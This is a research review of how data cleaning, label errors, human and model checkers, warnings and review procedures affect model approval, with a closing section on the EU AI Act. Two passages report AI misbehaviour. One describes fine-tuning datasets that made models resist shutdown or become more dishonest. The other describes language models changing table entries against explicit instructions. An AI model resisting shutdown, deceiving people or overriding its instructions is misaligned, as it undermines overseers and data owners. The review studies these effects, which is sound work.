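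*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* warns that cleaning can also remove valid but unusual records, and that people find this hard to trace afterwards. For example, a rule that treats extreme blood test results as mistakes might delete the sickest patients' records. Similarly, if one group of people leaves more questions blank, deleting every incomplete form removes a larger share of that group from the data. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) argues that this kind of bias can make a model's decisions less fair.

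### When automated cleaning makes models less fair

Automated data-cleaning tools save hours, but they can harm the people a model makes decisions about. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested this in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024). They trained 26,400 models on original and automatically repaired versions of five datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and compared the results for groups defined by sex, race or age.

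The researchers measured fairness in two ways. For a bank that predicts who will repay a loan, predictive parity means that approved applicants from every group are equally likely to repay. Equal opportunity means that applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan, whatever their group. The table gives the share of comparisons in which automated cleaning made a statistically significant difference.

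| What the tools repaired | Accuracy | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 44% better, 13% worse | 31% better, 22% worse | 15% better, 37% worse |
| Outliers | 22% better, 48% worse | 15% better, 24% worse | 4% better, 49% worse |
| Suspected wrong labels | 62% better, 24% worse | 33% better, 48% worse | 81% better, 5% worse |

Overall, cleaning made models less fair in 212 of 636 comparisons and fairer in 108. Excluding the comparisons that involved outliers, which were well over half of the total, cleaning made models less fair in 75 and fairer in 73. For suspected wrong labels alone, fairness improved in 24 comparisons and worsened in 11. The study therefore gives good reason to be wary of automatically "correcting" unusual values, but much weaker reason to leave wrong labels alone.

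Outlier repair probably did harm because many of the values it replaced were correct. The rule that flagged the largest share of records worsened fairness in half of its comparisons, while a more cautious rule did so in a quarter. But nobody had a verified version of the data, so Guha and colleagues could not count the mistaken repairs. They also left the test labels unrepaired in the experiments on wrong labels, so the fairness scores may reflect some of the original errors.

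A careful team could usually clean data without making the model less fair. At least one cleaning method achieved this in 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure. Finding that method requires training and comparing several models, which takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

While extending CleanML's software, Guha and colleagues found a bug that sometimes attached a score to the wrong cleaning method. The developers fixed the bug, but it is unclear how much it affected the published CleanML results described earlier.

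### One team's costs and another's savings

A company can refuse to pay for data cleaning that would save it money, as an invented example shows. Suppose an insurer suspects that wrong labels are making its fraud model flag honest customers. The data team could recheck 10,000 claims in 1,000 hours, at £40 an hour. Senior investigators would settle the hardest 500 cases in 250 hours, at £80 an hour. The launch would slip by four weeks, costing the product team £5,000 a week in lost savings. In return, the model would wrongly flag 2,000 fewer claims in its first year, saving the claims department £60 on each.

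| Account (all figures invented) | Cost of cleaning | Saving in the first year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | £40,000 | £0 | −£40,000 |
| Investigators | £20,000 | £0 | −£20,000 |
| Product team | £20,000 | £0 | −£20,000 |
| Claims department | £0 | £120,000 | +£120,000 |
| Whole company | £80,000 | £120,000 | +£40,000 |

The company gains £40,000, but three of the four teams lose money, including the only one that can start the work. If the test labels contain the same errors and nobody corrects them, the new model may score lower than the old one, which would make the data team's results look worse after it had spent £40,000. The budget also does not account for the honest customers who were suspected of fraud.

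Refusing to clean the data is not always a sign of bad incentives, though. Cleaning often makes little difference, and the insurer can't be sure that the labels are the cause. If there is a 50% chance of saving £120,000, the expected saving is £60,000, which is less than the £80,000 cost of cleaning. Cleaning would be worth it in the first year only if the chance of success were above two-thirds.

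Rechecking 300 claims might settle the question more cheaply. It would take 30 hours and cost £1,200. If it reliably showed whether the labels were the problem, the company could pay for the full cleaning only when it would help, for an expected gain of 0.5 × £40,000 − £1,200 = £18,800. But the data team would have to pay even for this check, and would gain nothing from doing so.

### Whether pay and visibility would change the choice

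If the organisational view is right, reviewers should choose differently when somebody else pays for checking and the results are as easy to see as an accuracy score. None of the interview studies tested this by changing people's pay or the information they had. They offer only anecdotes, which support different conclusions.

A community health worker in India stopped trying to collect good data because the salary was the same either way. Elsewhere, a healthcare project gave data collectors a live display of data quality, and quality reportedly improved. These accounts fit the view well, but Sambasivan and colleagues also heard of field workers who made up data when they were paid for each task, and of high payments that led people to collect too many cases of one kind. Paying for data work by quantity may do harm.

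The best experimental evidence on visibility is still Erlei and colleagues' study, in which people almost never picked a system once they could see its low data quality score. Someone else had already checked the data, and participants could use the score without sacrificing anything, including accuracy. This suggests that people will act on data quality when they can compare it easily and lose nothing by doing so.

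Other results suggest that time and information aren't enough. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study missed most of the faults even when a researcher asked about each damaged feature. Better pay might not make people enjoy the work either. In CrowdFlower's survey, 57% of respondents named cleaning and organising data as the least enjoyable part of their job.

Splitting the group that can have the test labels checked, in the experiment proposed earlier, could separate these explanations. Half of the reviewers would pay for the check out of their own bonus. The other half would use a separate budget and get credit for any problem the check found. If the second half ordered the check much more often and acted on the results, cost and credit would explain a good part of the preference for the higher score. The choices of reviewers who turned down a free check or ignored a bad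 result would need a different explanation.

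## Whether people and models who check data find the errors

All three views depend on people being able to find errors in data. Reviewers are wrong to discount a report of bad labels only if the report is reliable. They are right to trust a good test score only if somebody can verify the test labels. And organisations should spend more on data work only if the extra checking finds errors. It is a bad sign that the data scientists missed most of the faults planted in census data, but they were trying to understand a model, not correct the records.

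### Five small cleaning tasks

*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* reports a survey of 51 people, mostly in technical jobs such as data science and software development. The typical participant spent 44% of their data work on cleaning. Participants completed five short tasks, the first in two steps, using invented records based on the Canadian census.

| Task | Response that the researchers counted as biased | Participants |
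|---|---|---|
| Flag suspicious records | Flagged an unusual but valid record, such as a woman working in construction | 31 of 51 |
| Reconsider after seeing an expert's flags | Moved towards the expert | 31 of the 46 who changed an answer |
| Flag suspicious records in a new table | Flagged a correct value for its formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals | 29 of 51 |
| Fill in a teacher's missing education level | Switched to a program's suggestion of "High School" | 5 of 51 |
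| Fill in a volunteer's missing income | Left it blank | 34 of 51 |
| Decide whether Li Wei and Wei Li are the same person | Merged two different people | 24 of 51 |

Participants were confident in their mistakes. Those who flagged a valid record gave a median confidence rating of 5, compared with 4 for all participants, and those who merged the two people were about as sure as those who kept them apart. An organisation therefore couldn't find the bad decisions by rechecking only the ones people felt unsure about.

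But some of these responses are easy to defend. A program may treat "BACHELORS" and "Bachelor's" as two levels of education, so someone cleaning data has good reason to flag the difference. The researchers thought zero was a sensible income for a volunteer, but a volunteer may have a pension. Manoj and colleagues even called their paper on materials data *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*. Li Wei earned $72,000 as an "HR Manager" and Wei Li earned $71,000 as a "People Operations Lead", and those titles describe much the same job. Following an expert is often sensible too. The first result is the most convincing, because a woman working in construction is not a sign of a data error.

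Only 5 of 51 people switched to the program's wrong suggestion, but this is weak evidence against automation bias. The suggestion was implausible, because most teachers have a degree. It came with no accuracy figure, and participants saw it only after choosing their own answer. A fairer test would offer a believable wrong answer from a program that people had read was 94% accurate.

The sample is also too small to rule much out. The researchers treated a switching rate of up to 10% as tolerable, and their test could detect a higher rate only if at least 10 of the 51 participants switched. The 95% interval runs from 4.3% to 21.0%, so the true rate could be as high as one person in five.

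The survey also compared subgroups and found no sign that experience protects people. Senior participants showed more bias on most tasks. People in data-focused jobs moved further towards the expert, although they flagged fewer valid records. These groups were small, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory.

A larger gap is that the survey counted false alarms and unhelpful repairs but not how many real errors people missed.

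### Checking labels suggested by an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both missed errors and false alarms. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value for one year and type of emission, and accepted or rejected the value. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying mistakes that language models make. Teams often produce training data in a similar way, by having people review labels that a model proposes.

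The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the seven suggestions were wrong. On average, participants judged about two-thirds of all seven correctly. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. They were slightly more accurate overall than the other participants, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra effort discouraged people from correcting the AI, as Beck and colleagues stress, but it didn't make the checking worse overall. Perhaps having to find the right value led some people to notice that the AI's suggestion was correct.

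Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier. Those with a negative view of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate even though they also rejected more correct values. This fits the automation bias view well. But the researchers could not assign people an attitude, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. The study also had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

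A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, which is some evidence against the idea that better rewards would fix data checking. But the incentive was weak, since only the most accurate 10% of participants earned the bonus, which was £0.75 on top of £1.95. Participants may also have been doing their best already.

It also made no difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. If a good start led people to trust a system, those who saw three correct values should have missed more errors later. But the researchers describe no feedback during the task, so participants could have known about a bad start only if they had caught the errors themselves. A reviewer who reads an accuracy figure gets a much clearer signal of how reliable the system is.

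The kind of error had by far the largest effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the labelling rules. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

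That pattern is a problem for a reviewer who worries about systematic errors. Typing mistakes are usually random, but a person who misunderstands a rule, or a program that encodes it wrongly, will break it the same way every time. So the errors that people are worst at catching are probably also the ones a model is most likely to learn.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary data than they did here, because most ordinary labels are right. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims labelled "fraud" or "honest", and 5% of the labels are wrong. A checker catches 77% of the wrong labels but also rejects 10% of the right ones. With only two labels, rejecting one means switching to the other, so the checker corrects 385 of the 500 wrong labels but makes 950 right ones wrong, leaving 1,065 wrong labels in the data.

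If a share e of the labels is wrong, this kind of checking reduces the number of errors only when

false-alarm rate < catch rate × e / (1 − e)

For the insurer, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 4%, or below 1.6% if the checker caught only 31% of the errors. So a reviewer who hears that somebody checked the data needs to know how often the checker was wrong, as well as how many labels they changed.

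### Problems that readers cannot see in the data

Even experts who read the data carefully may be unable to see some problems. Developers often train a language model further on sample questions and answers, and this can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset about business skills that made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after the model's release.

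Ye and colleagues used automated searches to create 6,575 small datasets with such side effects. One begins with advice on making carbonara, clearing a slow drain, training a kitten, pruning roses and visiting Tokyo. A model trained on it became more likely to recommend academic careers.

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers, mostly at PhD level, to read some of the datasets and guess which of eight behaviours each would produce. The options included resisting being shut down and becoming distressed under criticism. Four people failed an attention check, so the analysis covers the other 21. The team also gave the same task to several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

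| | Machine learning researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning at length | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behaviour that the dataset produced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

Random guessing does so well in the first row because most datasets produced several of the eight behaviours. About 67% of the datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often, and most of its extra credit in the first row came from doing so. The second row is therefore better evidence of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the people in that row, but it still missed more than 40% of the effects.

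Participants struggled partly because the searches had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict. They did 24 points better than chance on the least surprising datasets but only 5 points better on the most surprising. They also read quickly, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in about two-thirds of cases they looked only at the ten examples, out of 150, that were shown by default. The practitioners whom Qian and colleagues interviewed at Google had similar habits.

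The side effects were often small, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. More importantly, these datasets differ from the mislabelled data in the rest of the debate because their individual answers could all be correct, so fixing mistakes could not have repaired the carbonara dataset.

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have helped either, because a model that gives good advice on cooking and drains would pass a test on those subjects, whatever it said about careers. Someone would have had to suspect the side effect and test for it. Inspection is more likely to find ordinary label errors, at least when they are as obvious as a smiling face labelled "sad".

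### Models as checkers

Organisations with too much data to read increasingly ask models to check it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models spot flaws in a written plan, which is part of reviewing a model's documentation. The researchers took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed 2% of the text. Language models then judged which design was sounder in each of 1,858 pairs, seeing every pair in both orders.

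The best two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders for about 78–79% of the pairs, where random guessing would score 25%. The test itself contains errors, which make the models look a little worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues estimate, from a check by people with graduate training, that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A perfect judge that had to guess on the rest would score about 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25, or roughly 90%. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for models.

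A reviewer usually sees only one design. When the models rated each design separately, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher rating in only 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

In many of their mistakes, the models named the flaw but excused it because the design disclosed it or because other researchers do the same thing. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists reasoned similarly about the strange spike in their age chart. Two models that the researchers tested further did better when told that one of the designs contained a flaw. So it may help to ask a model what is wrong with a dataset instead of whether the dataset is sound, although that could produce more false alarms. Only 2.8% of the planted flaws involved test data leaking into training, and most of the others concerned the logic of the experiment, so the study is only indirect evidence about finding data errors.

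Knowledge from outside the dataset helps language models do better than simple rules in some checks. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) put wrong brand names in some of 500 Amazon product listings. A language model scored 0.833 at finding them and a simple rule scored 0.721, on a scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. The model could draw on what it knew about which brands make which products. It did no better than simple rules at matching listings of the same product.

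That advantage shrinks when the records are unfamiliar. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, asked models to repair a table of films in which some entries gave a range of years instead of one year. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, corrected 91% of these entries, but 18% after the researchers replaced the names in the table with invented ones and left the ranges unchanged. An insurer's claims are more like the invented films, since no model was trained on text about them.

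Models can also put their own knowledge above the instructions. Yang and colleagues gave 57 well-known films the wrong director and treated those entries as values that should not be changed. Four commercial models each changed between 39 and 57 of them. When explicitly told to go by the table, one model changed none, but the others still changed between 10 and 23. The owner of a dataset would often want a false director corrected, but might have reasons to keep an entry that looks wrong, and the model may change it anyway.

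### When the checker has learned the same mistake

A more basic problem is that a model trained on the same kind of labels it checks can learn their errors. The automated driving team interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues used such a model to choose which labels to recheck. This works well for isolated mistakes. If most lane markings are in the right place, the model learns where they belong, and a misplaced one stands out. But if the labelling team always misplaces them in the same way, the model learns to misplace them too. Gopinath and colleagues write that the question then becomes whether the checker's own data is good.

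Using a model to check data can fail badly, as the earlier example of the two fraud models shows. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them in the group with reversed labels, and rechecks every claim where a model disagrees with the recorded label. Model D has learned the reversed labels and model C hasn't.

| | Checked by model D | Checked by model C |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | 88% of 1,000 = 880 |
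| Right labels flagged | 10% of 9,000 = 900 | 12% of 9,000 = 1,080 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 5% | 45% |

With model D, the insurer would recheck 950 claims, find 50 wrong labels and probably conclude that the data had few errors. The claims that D did not flag would have a higher error rate, about 10.5%. Employing more people to recheck the flagged claims wouldn't help, because D would not flag 950 of the 1,000 errors.

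The same thing can happen when researchers test a data checker with an answer key that contains the mistake. *AutoDataBench* (2026) reduces this risk by corrupting only the training data. A checker gets credit if a model trained on the data it repaired does well on the unaltered test data.

Rayyan, a table of medical articles that researchers often use to test cleaning tools, lacks that protection. It comes in two versions, one supposedly full of errors and one supposedly corrected, and a tool earns credit when its repairs match the corrected version. Yang and colleagues found errors in the corrected version, apparently introduced by a spreadsheet program. For example, the date 1/1/13 became 1/13/01.

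A cleaning tool called TabClean got credit for 461 repairs to this table, but 434 of them reproduced the damage to the dates. DeepSeek's model replaced a garbled journal number, "Mar-22", with the number listed in PubMed, a database of medical papers, but got no credit because the answer key had "22-Mar". Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 44 dates against PubMed and found that the year of publication was right in 42 of the supposedly wrong versions and one of the "corrected" versions.

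## How to design oversight so that data evidence counts

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people examine, question and stop an automated system. People often miss data errors, or know about them and carry on, so permission to object is not enough. Researchers have tried giving people warnings, accuracy figures, sample errors and descriptions of a system's limits. Most of these experiments studied how people take an AI's advice on single cases, and none told people about errors in training labels, so they are only indirect evidence about how to approve a model.

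### Warnings and instructions to be careful

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each image showed a mixture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. Participants classified 60 images with an AI's recommendations and then 25 more without them. The AI was right about 50 of the 60, but it was wrong every time the mixture had one ratio (40% dark cells in the first experiment, 60% in the others). Anyone could catch this systematic error by looking at the cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the images with that ratio.

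| Participants | What they read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 243 people online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
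| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the student experiment that designers should state a system's risk of error instead of its accuracy. The averages favor stating the risk, but the two wordings did not differ significantly at any stage. People who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than people who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Perhaps any figure makes people a little more careful.

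While the AI was on, the general warning nearly halved errors in one experiment and hardly changed them in the next. Across both experiments, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, compared with 4% for people who never had the AI. By this rough calculation, the warning removed less than a third of the errors that the AI caused. It may have helped more after the AI was switched off. In the last experiment, unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than those who had worked alone (24% against 6%). Warned participants had an error rate of 15%, which was not significantly different from either group's.

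In the last experiment, over 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed it. People can't tell from an overall error rate where the errors are, and this AI was wrong about 17% of all images but 100% of one kind. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that 6% of a model's training labels are wrong can't tell from that figure where the wrong labels are.

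Telling people to be sceptical did no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted 216 images alone and later sorted them again with what they believed was AI advice. The advice's accuracy was about 90% at the beginning and end but fell as low as 45% in the middle. Everyone read that the AI was good but might make errors. Half also read that its errors could be obvious, that human intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

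The cautioned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, so the instruction gave almost no protection. Cautioned people also gained slightly less from correct advice. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, which is too strong. With the AI's help, people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart improved by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other, on a scale where 0 means guessing, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Later in the paper, they describe the result as no change with a slight tendency to worsen. They also mention Bo and colleagues' experiment, in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance. That disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, while Peters and Scharlau's instruction and Vicente and Matute's warnings came at the start.

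A warning can at least get people to check more carefully. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. Each person did this for two jobs, and both times the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the degree title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's own page.

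People who read that such systems make errors, and who were told to check the ratings, checked more than people who read only basic instructions. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible but did not check more. An organisation that simply makes reviewers sign for a model may therefore not get them to check it more.

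It is less clear whether the extra checking led to better choices. People who opened more pages picked better applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but this may be because conscientious people both check more and choose better. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but self-ratings don't establish that the decisions were better.

### Disclosing accuracy and limitations

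A true accuracy figure seems to help most when a system is worse than people expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right about one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned how many it had got right, but not which ones.

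| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess: not told / told its accuracy | Change from own accuracy, in points: not told / told |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | −5 / +0.4 |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | −2 / +2 |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | +10 / +10 |

People who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Disclosing the accuracy therefore made no difference to those with the 60% version, and led the others to switch less.

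The evidence that knowing the AI's accuracy improved people's answers is weaker than the evidence that it changed their switching. With the worst AI, people who knew its accuracy finished with 25% of their answers right, and people who didn't know finished with 26%. The apparent benefit arises because the uninformed group started with more correct answers, about 31% compared with 25%, and so had more to lose. That initial gap must have been due to chance, since nobody had seen the AI yet.

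The disclosed figure was also exactly right, because the researchers had counted the AI's correct guesses on the same five transcripts. A reviewer's figure may be wrong. Model D, the fraud model that had learned reversed labels, scored 90.5% on the faulty test, but its true accuracy was 81.5%. Disclosing the 90.5% figure would make people rely more on the wrong model, and restating it as a 9.5% error rate would not help.

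Designers could also describe a system's limitations in words. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's output, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a great deal.

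Learning about this weakness affected how people rated individual verdicts, compared with people who saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system once the researchers controlled for differences such as how readily people trust AI in general. Unconfident examples alone made no clear difference. The lack of a reliable effect on overall trust is discouraging for model approval, because a reviewer has to judge the whole system.

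Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the set of 15 cases mattered much more than the introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so some of that 31% is built into the measure. For the trust ratings alone, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%, which makes the introduction look nearly as important.

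### Showing people the errors

In the experiment that most resembles approving a model, people saw examples of the models' mistakes. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 277 people to choose between two systems that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. System A was 87% accurate and system B 89%. Participants saw these figures and how each system had classified the same four reviews, with the words that had influenced its answer highlighted.

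Some participants saw highlights showing that system B repeatedly treated the word "recommend" as a sign of a negative review. Others saw highlights that were wrong with no consistent pattern. Participants who saw the pattern were less likely to choose system B and more likely to give the highlighted words as their reason. One wrote that they couldn't "wrap my head around why 'recommend' would be classified as negative". So people will give up some accuracy when they can see a systematic fault.

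The faults affected choices and trust differently. Seeing the pattern changed which system people chose but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted either one. Seeing reviews that the systems had misjudged lowered trust in both systems but didn't change which one people chose. Asking only about trust would have suggested that the pattern didn't matter.

System B was only two points ahead, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a ten-point lead. The faults were in the explanations of the systems' answers, not in training labels, and the researchers picked the examples by hand. They also excluded people who called themselves machine learning experts. In a smaller follow-up, system B treated the word "women" as negative, and some participants called the system sexist. But all 57 participants saw that pattern, so the follow-up cannot show how many would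 have chosen system B without it, and the sample was small.

Examples have to be relevant to the fault, because irrelevant detail can make matters worse. The bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, described earlier, tested "trust junk", the researchers' term for displays that raise trust without helping anyone judge the model. The fullest display included charts of grades and other features that the model ignored. It also showed the real exam results of similar past candidates instead of the model's predictions for them, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

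More people agreed with the model when they saw all this, although most ratings of its fairness did not change significantly. The exception was racial fairness, which people who saw the least information rated 3.9 out of 7 and both other groups rated 4.8. Those who saw the least were also the most likely to mention a problem with race or gender, though only 12 of the 28 did. Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule.

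A reviewer who saw the model's accuracy for Black men would have recognized the problem without any charts. The model was less accurate than a rule that passes every candidate, and the two differ only in their predictions for Black men. So more of those men must have passed than failed, and the model must have been wrong about over half of them.

### From single cases to approving a model

A warning about an AI's advice is useful because people can then check the case themselves. Vicente and Matute's participants could look at the cells, and Kupfer and colleagues' could open an applicant's page. A reviewer with only an accuracy score and a note about bad labels has nothing similar to check. Unless somebody has relabelled some cases, the warning can make the reviewer uneasy but can't help them judge which model is better.

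People who reject an AI's advice on a case fall back on their own judgement, which was very good in the cell task, but a reviewer who rejects one model usually has to accept another or leave the work to staff who also make mistakes. Greater suspicion of models in general doesn't help the reviewer choose between these options, and may lead them to reject a model that would have done more good than harm.

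Someone who takes advice on 60 cases has 60 chances to notice a pattern and change course, whereas approving a model is one decision that settles thousands of later cases. That makes the approval more important to get right, but it also spreads the effort of careful checking over more cases. Thirty hours of relabelling would be quite reasonable before approving a model that will process claims for years, though it would be absurd before accepting a single recommendation.

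### A review procedure

The following procedure tries to give the reviewer something to check. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Before anyone on the review sees the models' scores, write down the known problems in the data and how many records each one affects.
2. Ask someone who did not build the models to judge whether each problem follows a pattern and whether it also affects the test labels.
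3. Score the models on an independent clean test set.
4. Report the results separately for any group of cases that a data problem affects.
5. Name a person who can stop the release, and agree in advance which results would require it.

Recording the problems first is meant to keep a good score from making them seem unimportant. The support for this is indirect: Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing the advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order matters when people approve models. The record should be specific, such as "fraud labels reversed in claims from one office, about 10% of the total", because a general remark about data quality would be little better than the warnings above.

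The recommendation to have someone else judge the pattern is also an inference. The data scientists who explained away a strange spike in an age chart had no stake in the model, so independence alone won't make people good at judging patterns. But a developer whose launch depends on the answer has an added reason to decide that the errors are random. People in Bracamonte and colleagues' study responded to a pattern they could see, which suggests that the reviewer should include a few actual examples in the report.

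The clean test set has the firmest basis, although the argument for it is statistical, not psychological. If the new labels are right and the cases are typical, the test measures what the reviewer wants to know. Vicente and Matute's last experiment also gives good reason to hide the models' answers from whoever does the relabelling. On the images that the AI got wrong, people made errors 4% of the time when they worked alone and 32–35% when they could see its answer. But on the opposite mixture, which the AI got right, they made errors 13% of the time alone and 3–5% with its answer. A second person who relabels the same cases independently could catch some of the mistakes people make alone, without copying the model's.

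Relabellers should not see the recorded labels either, for the same reason. They should also get a random sample of cases rather than ones picked by a model, since model D would leave out nearly all of the reversed labels.

Separate results for the affected group would have exposed the bar exam model's flaws, but Correll and colleagues did not test whether participants would have acted on those results. The best evidence that reviewers would act on them is Erlei and colleagues' experiment with data quality scores.

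Kupfer and colleagues' experiment suggests that responsibility by itself does little. A person named to stop a release also needs time to read the results, the power to delay the launch, and an agreed rule to point to. In the organisations that Gopinath and colleagues studied, nobody was responsible for the whole chain from data to decisions, so this person would probably need access to several teams' records. Naming someone with those powers would plausibly stop more bad models, but this hasn't been tested.

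### How many cases to relabel

The example of models C and D shows how large a clean test set has to be. Their true accuracies are 88% and 81.5%, a gap of 6.5 points in favour of C, although D leads on the faulty test. If each model answers n relabelled cases and the two samples are independent, the standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / n + 0.815 × 0.185 / n)

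| Relabelled cases per model | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance that D still scores higher | Chance of a statistically significant lead for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points | 1.3 | 10% | 25% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 2.2 | 1.3% | 60% |
| 500 | 2.3 points | 2.9 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.1 | Under 0.01% | 98% |

The number of cases needed depends on the reviewer's task. With 300 cases, a reviewer who only has to pick a model would choose correctly almost 99% of the time. But there is a 40% chance that the better model's lead would not be statistically significant, so a reviewer who has to convince a sceptical product team that the apparent winner is worse would want 500 or more.

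The insurer can test both models on the same 300 claims instead of relabelling 600. In this example, sharing the claims leaves the standard error unchanged if the models' mistakes are unrelated within each group of claims, and reduces it if both models tend to get the same difficult claims wrong. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on only 15% of claims. The gap between the models is then about 2.9 standard errors with 300 claims. At the six minutes per claim assumed in the insurer's earlier budget, relabelling 300 claims takes 30 hours, and relabelling 1,000 takes 100.

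A reviewer can tell the models apart with far fewer claims by scoring the affected group separately. Among 300 claims chosen at random, about 30 should come from the group with reversed labels. Model C would get about 26 of those right and model D one or two. That difference is obvious without a significance test, and even ten claims from the group would probably reveal it. But this works only if somebody has already identified the group, so the list of data problems has to come first. Without it, the reviewer can only compare the overall scores, which differ by 6.5 points.

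These calculations assume that the new labels are correct. If 5% of them are wrong at random, the expected gap shrinks from 6.5 points to about 5.9, and a slightly larger sample can make up for that. But if the relabellers misunderstand a rule in the same way as the original labellers, a larger sample won't help. People were bad at catching rule-based errors in the emissions tables, so the insurer should have someone who knows the rules settle the disputed claims.

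### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both halves of the problem for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also manage steps such as labelling and cleaning, and identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that would prevent compliance.

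Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias.

An organisation could meet the wording of both articles and still approve model D. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and does not require test labels to come from a separate process. Article 14 is mainly about people who use a system's output rather than people who choose between models before release. It also calls for awareness, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants were aware that the AI made errors. Vicente and Matute, citing legal scholars, note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

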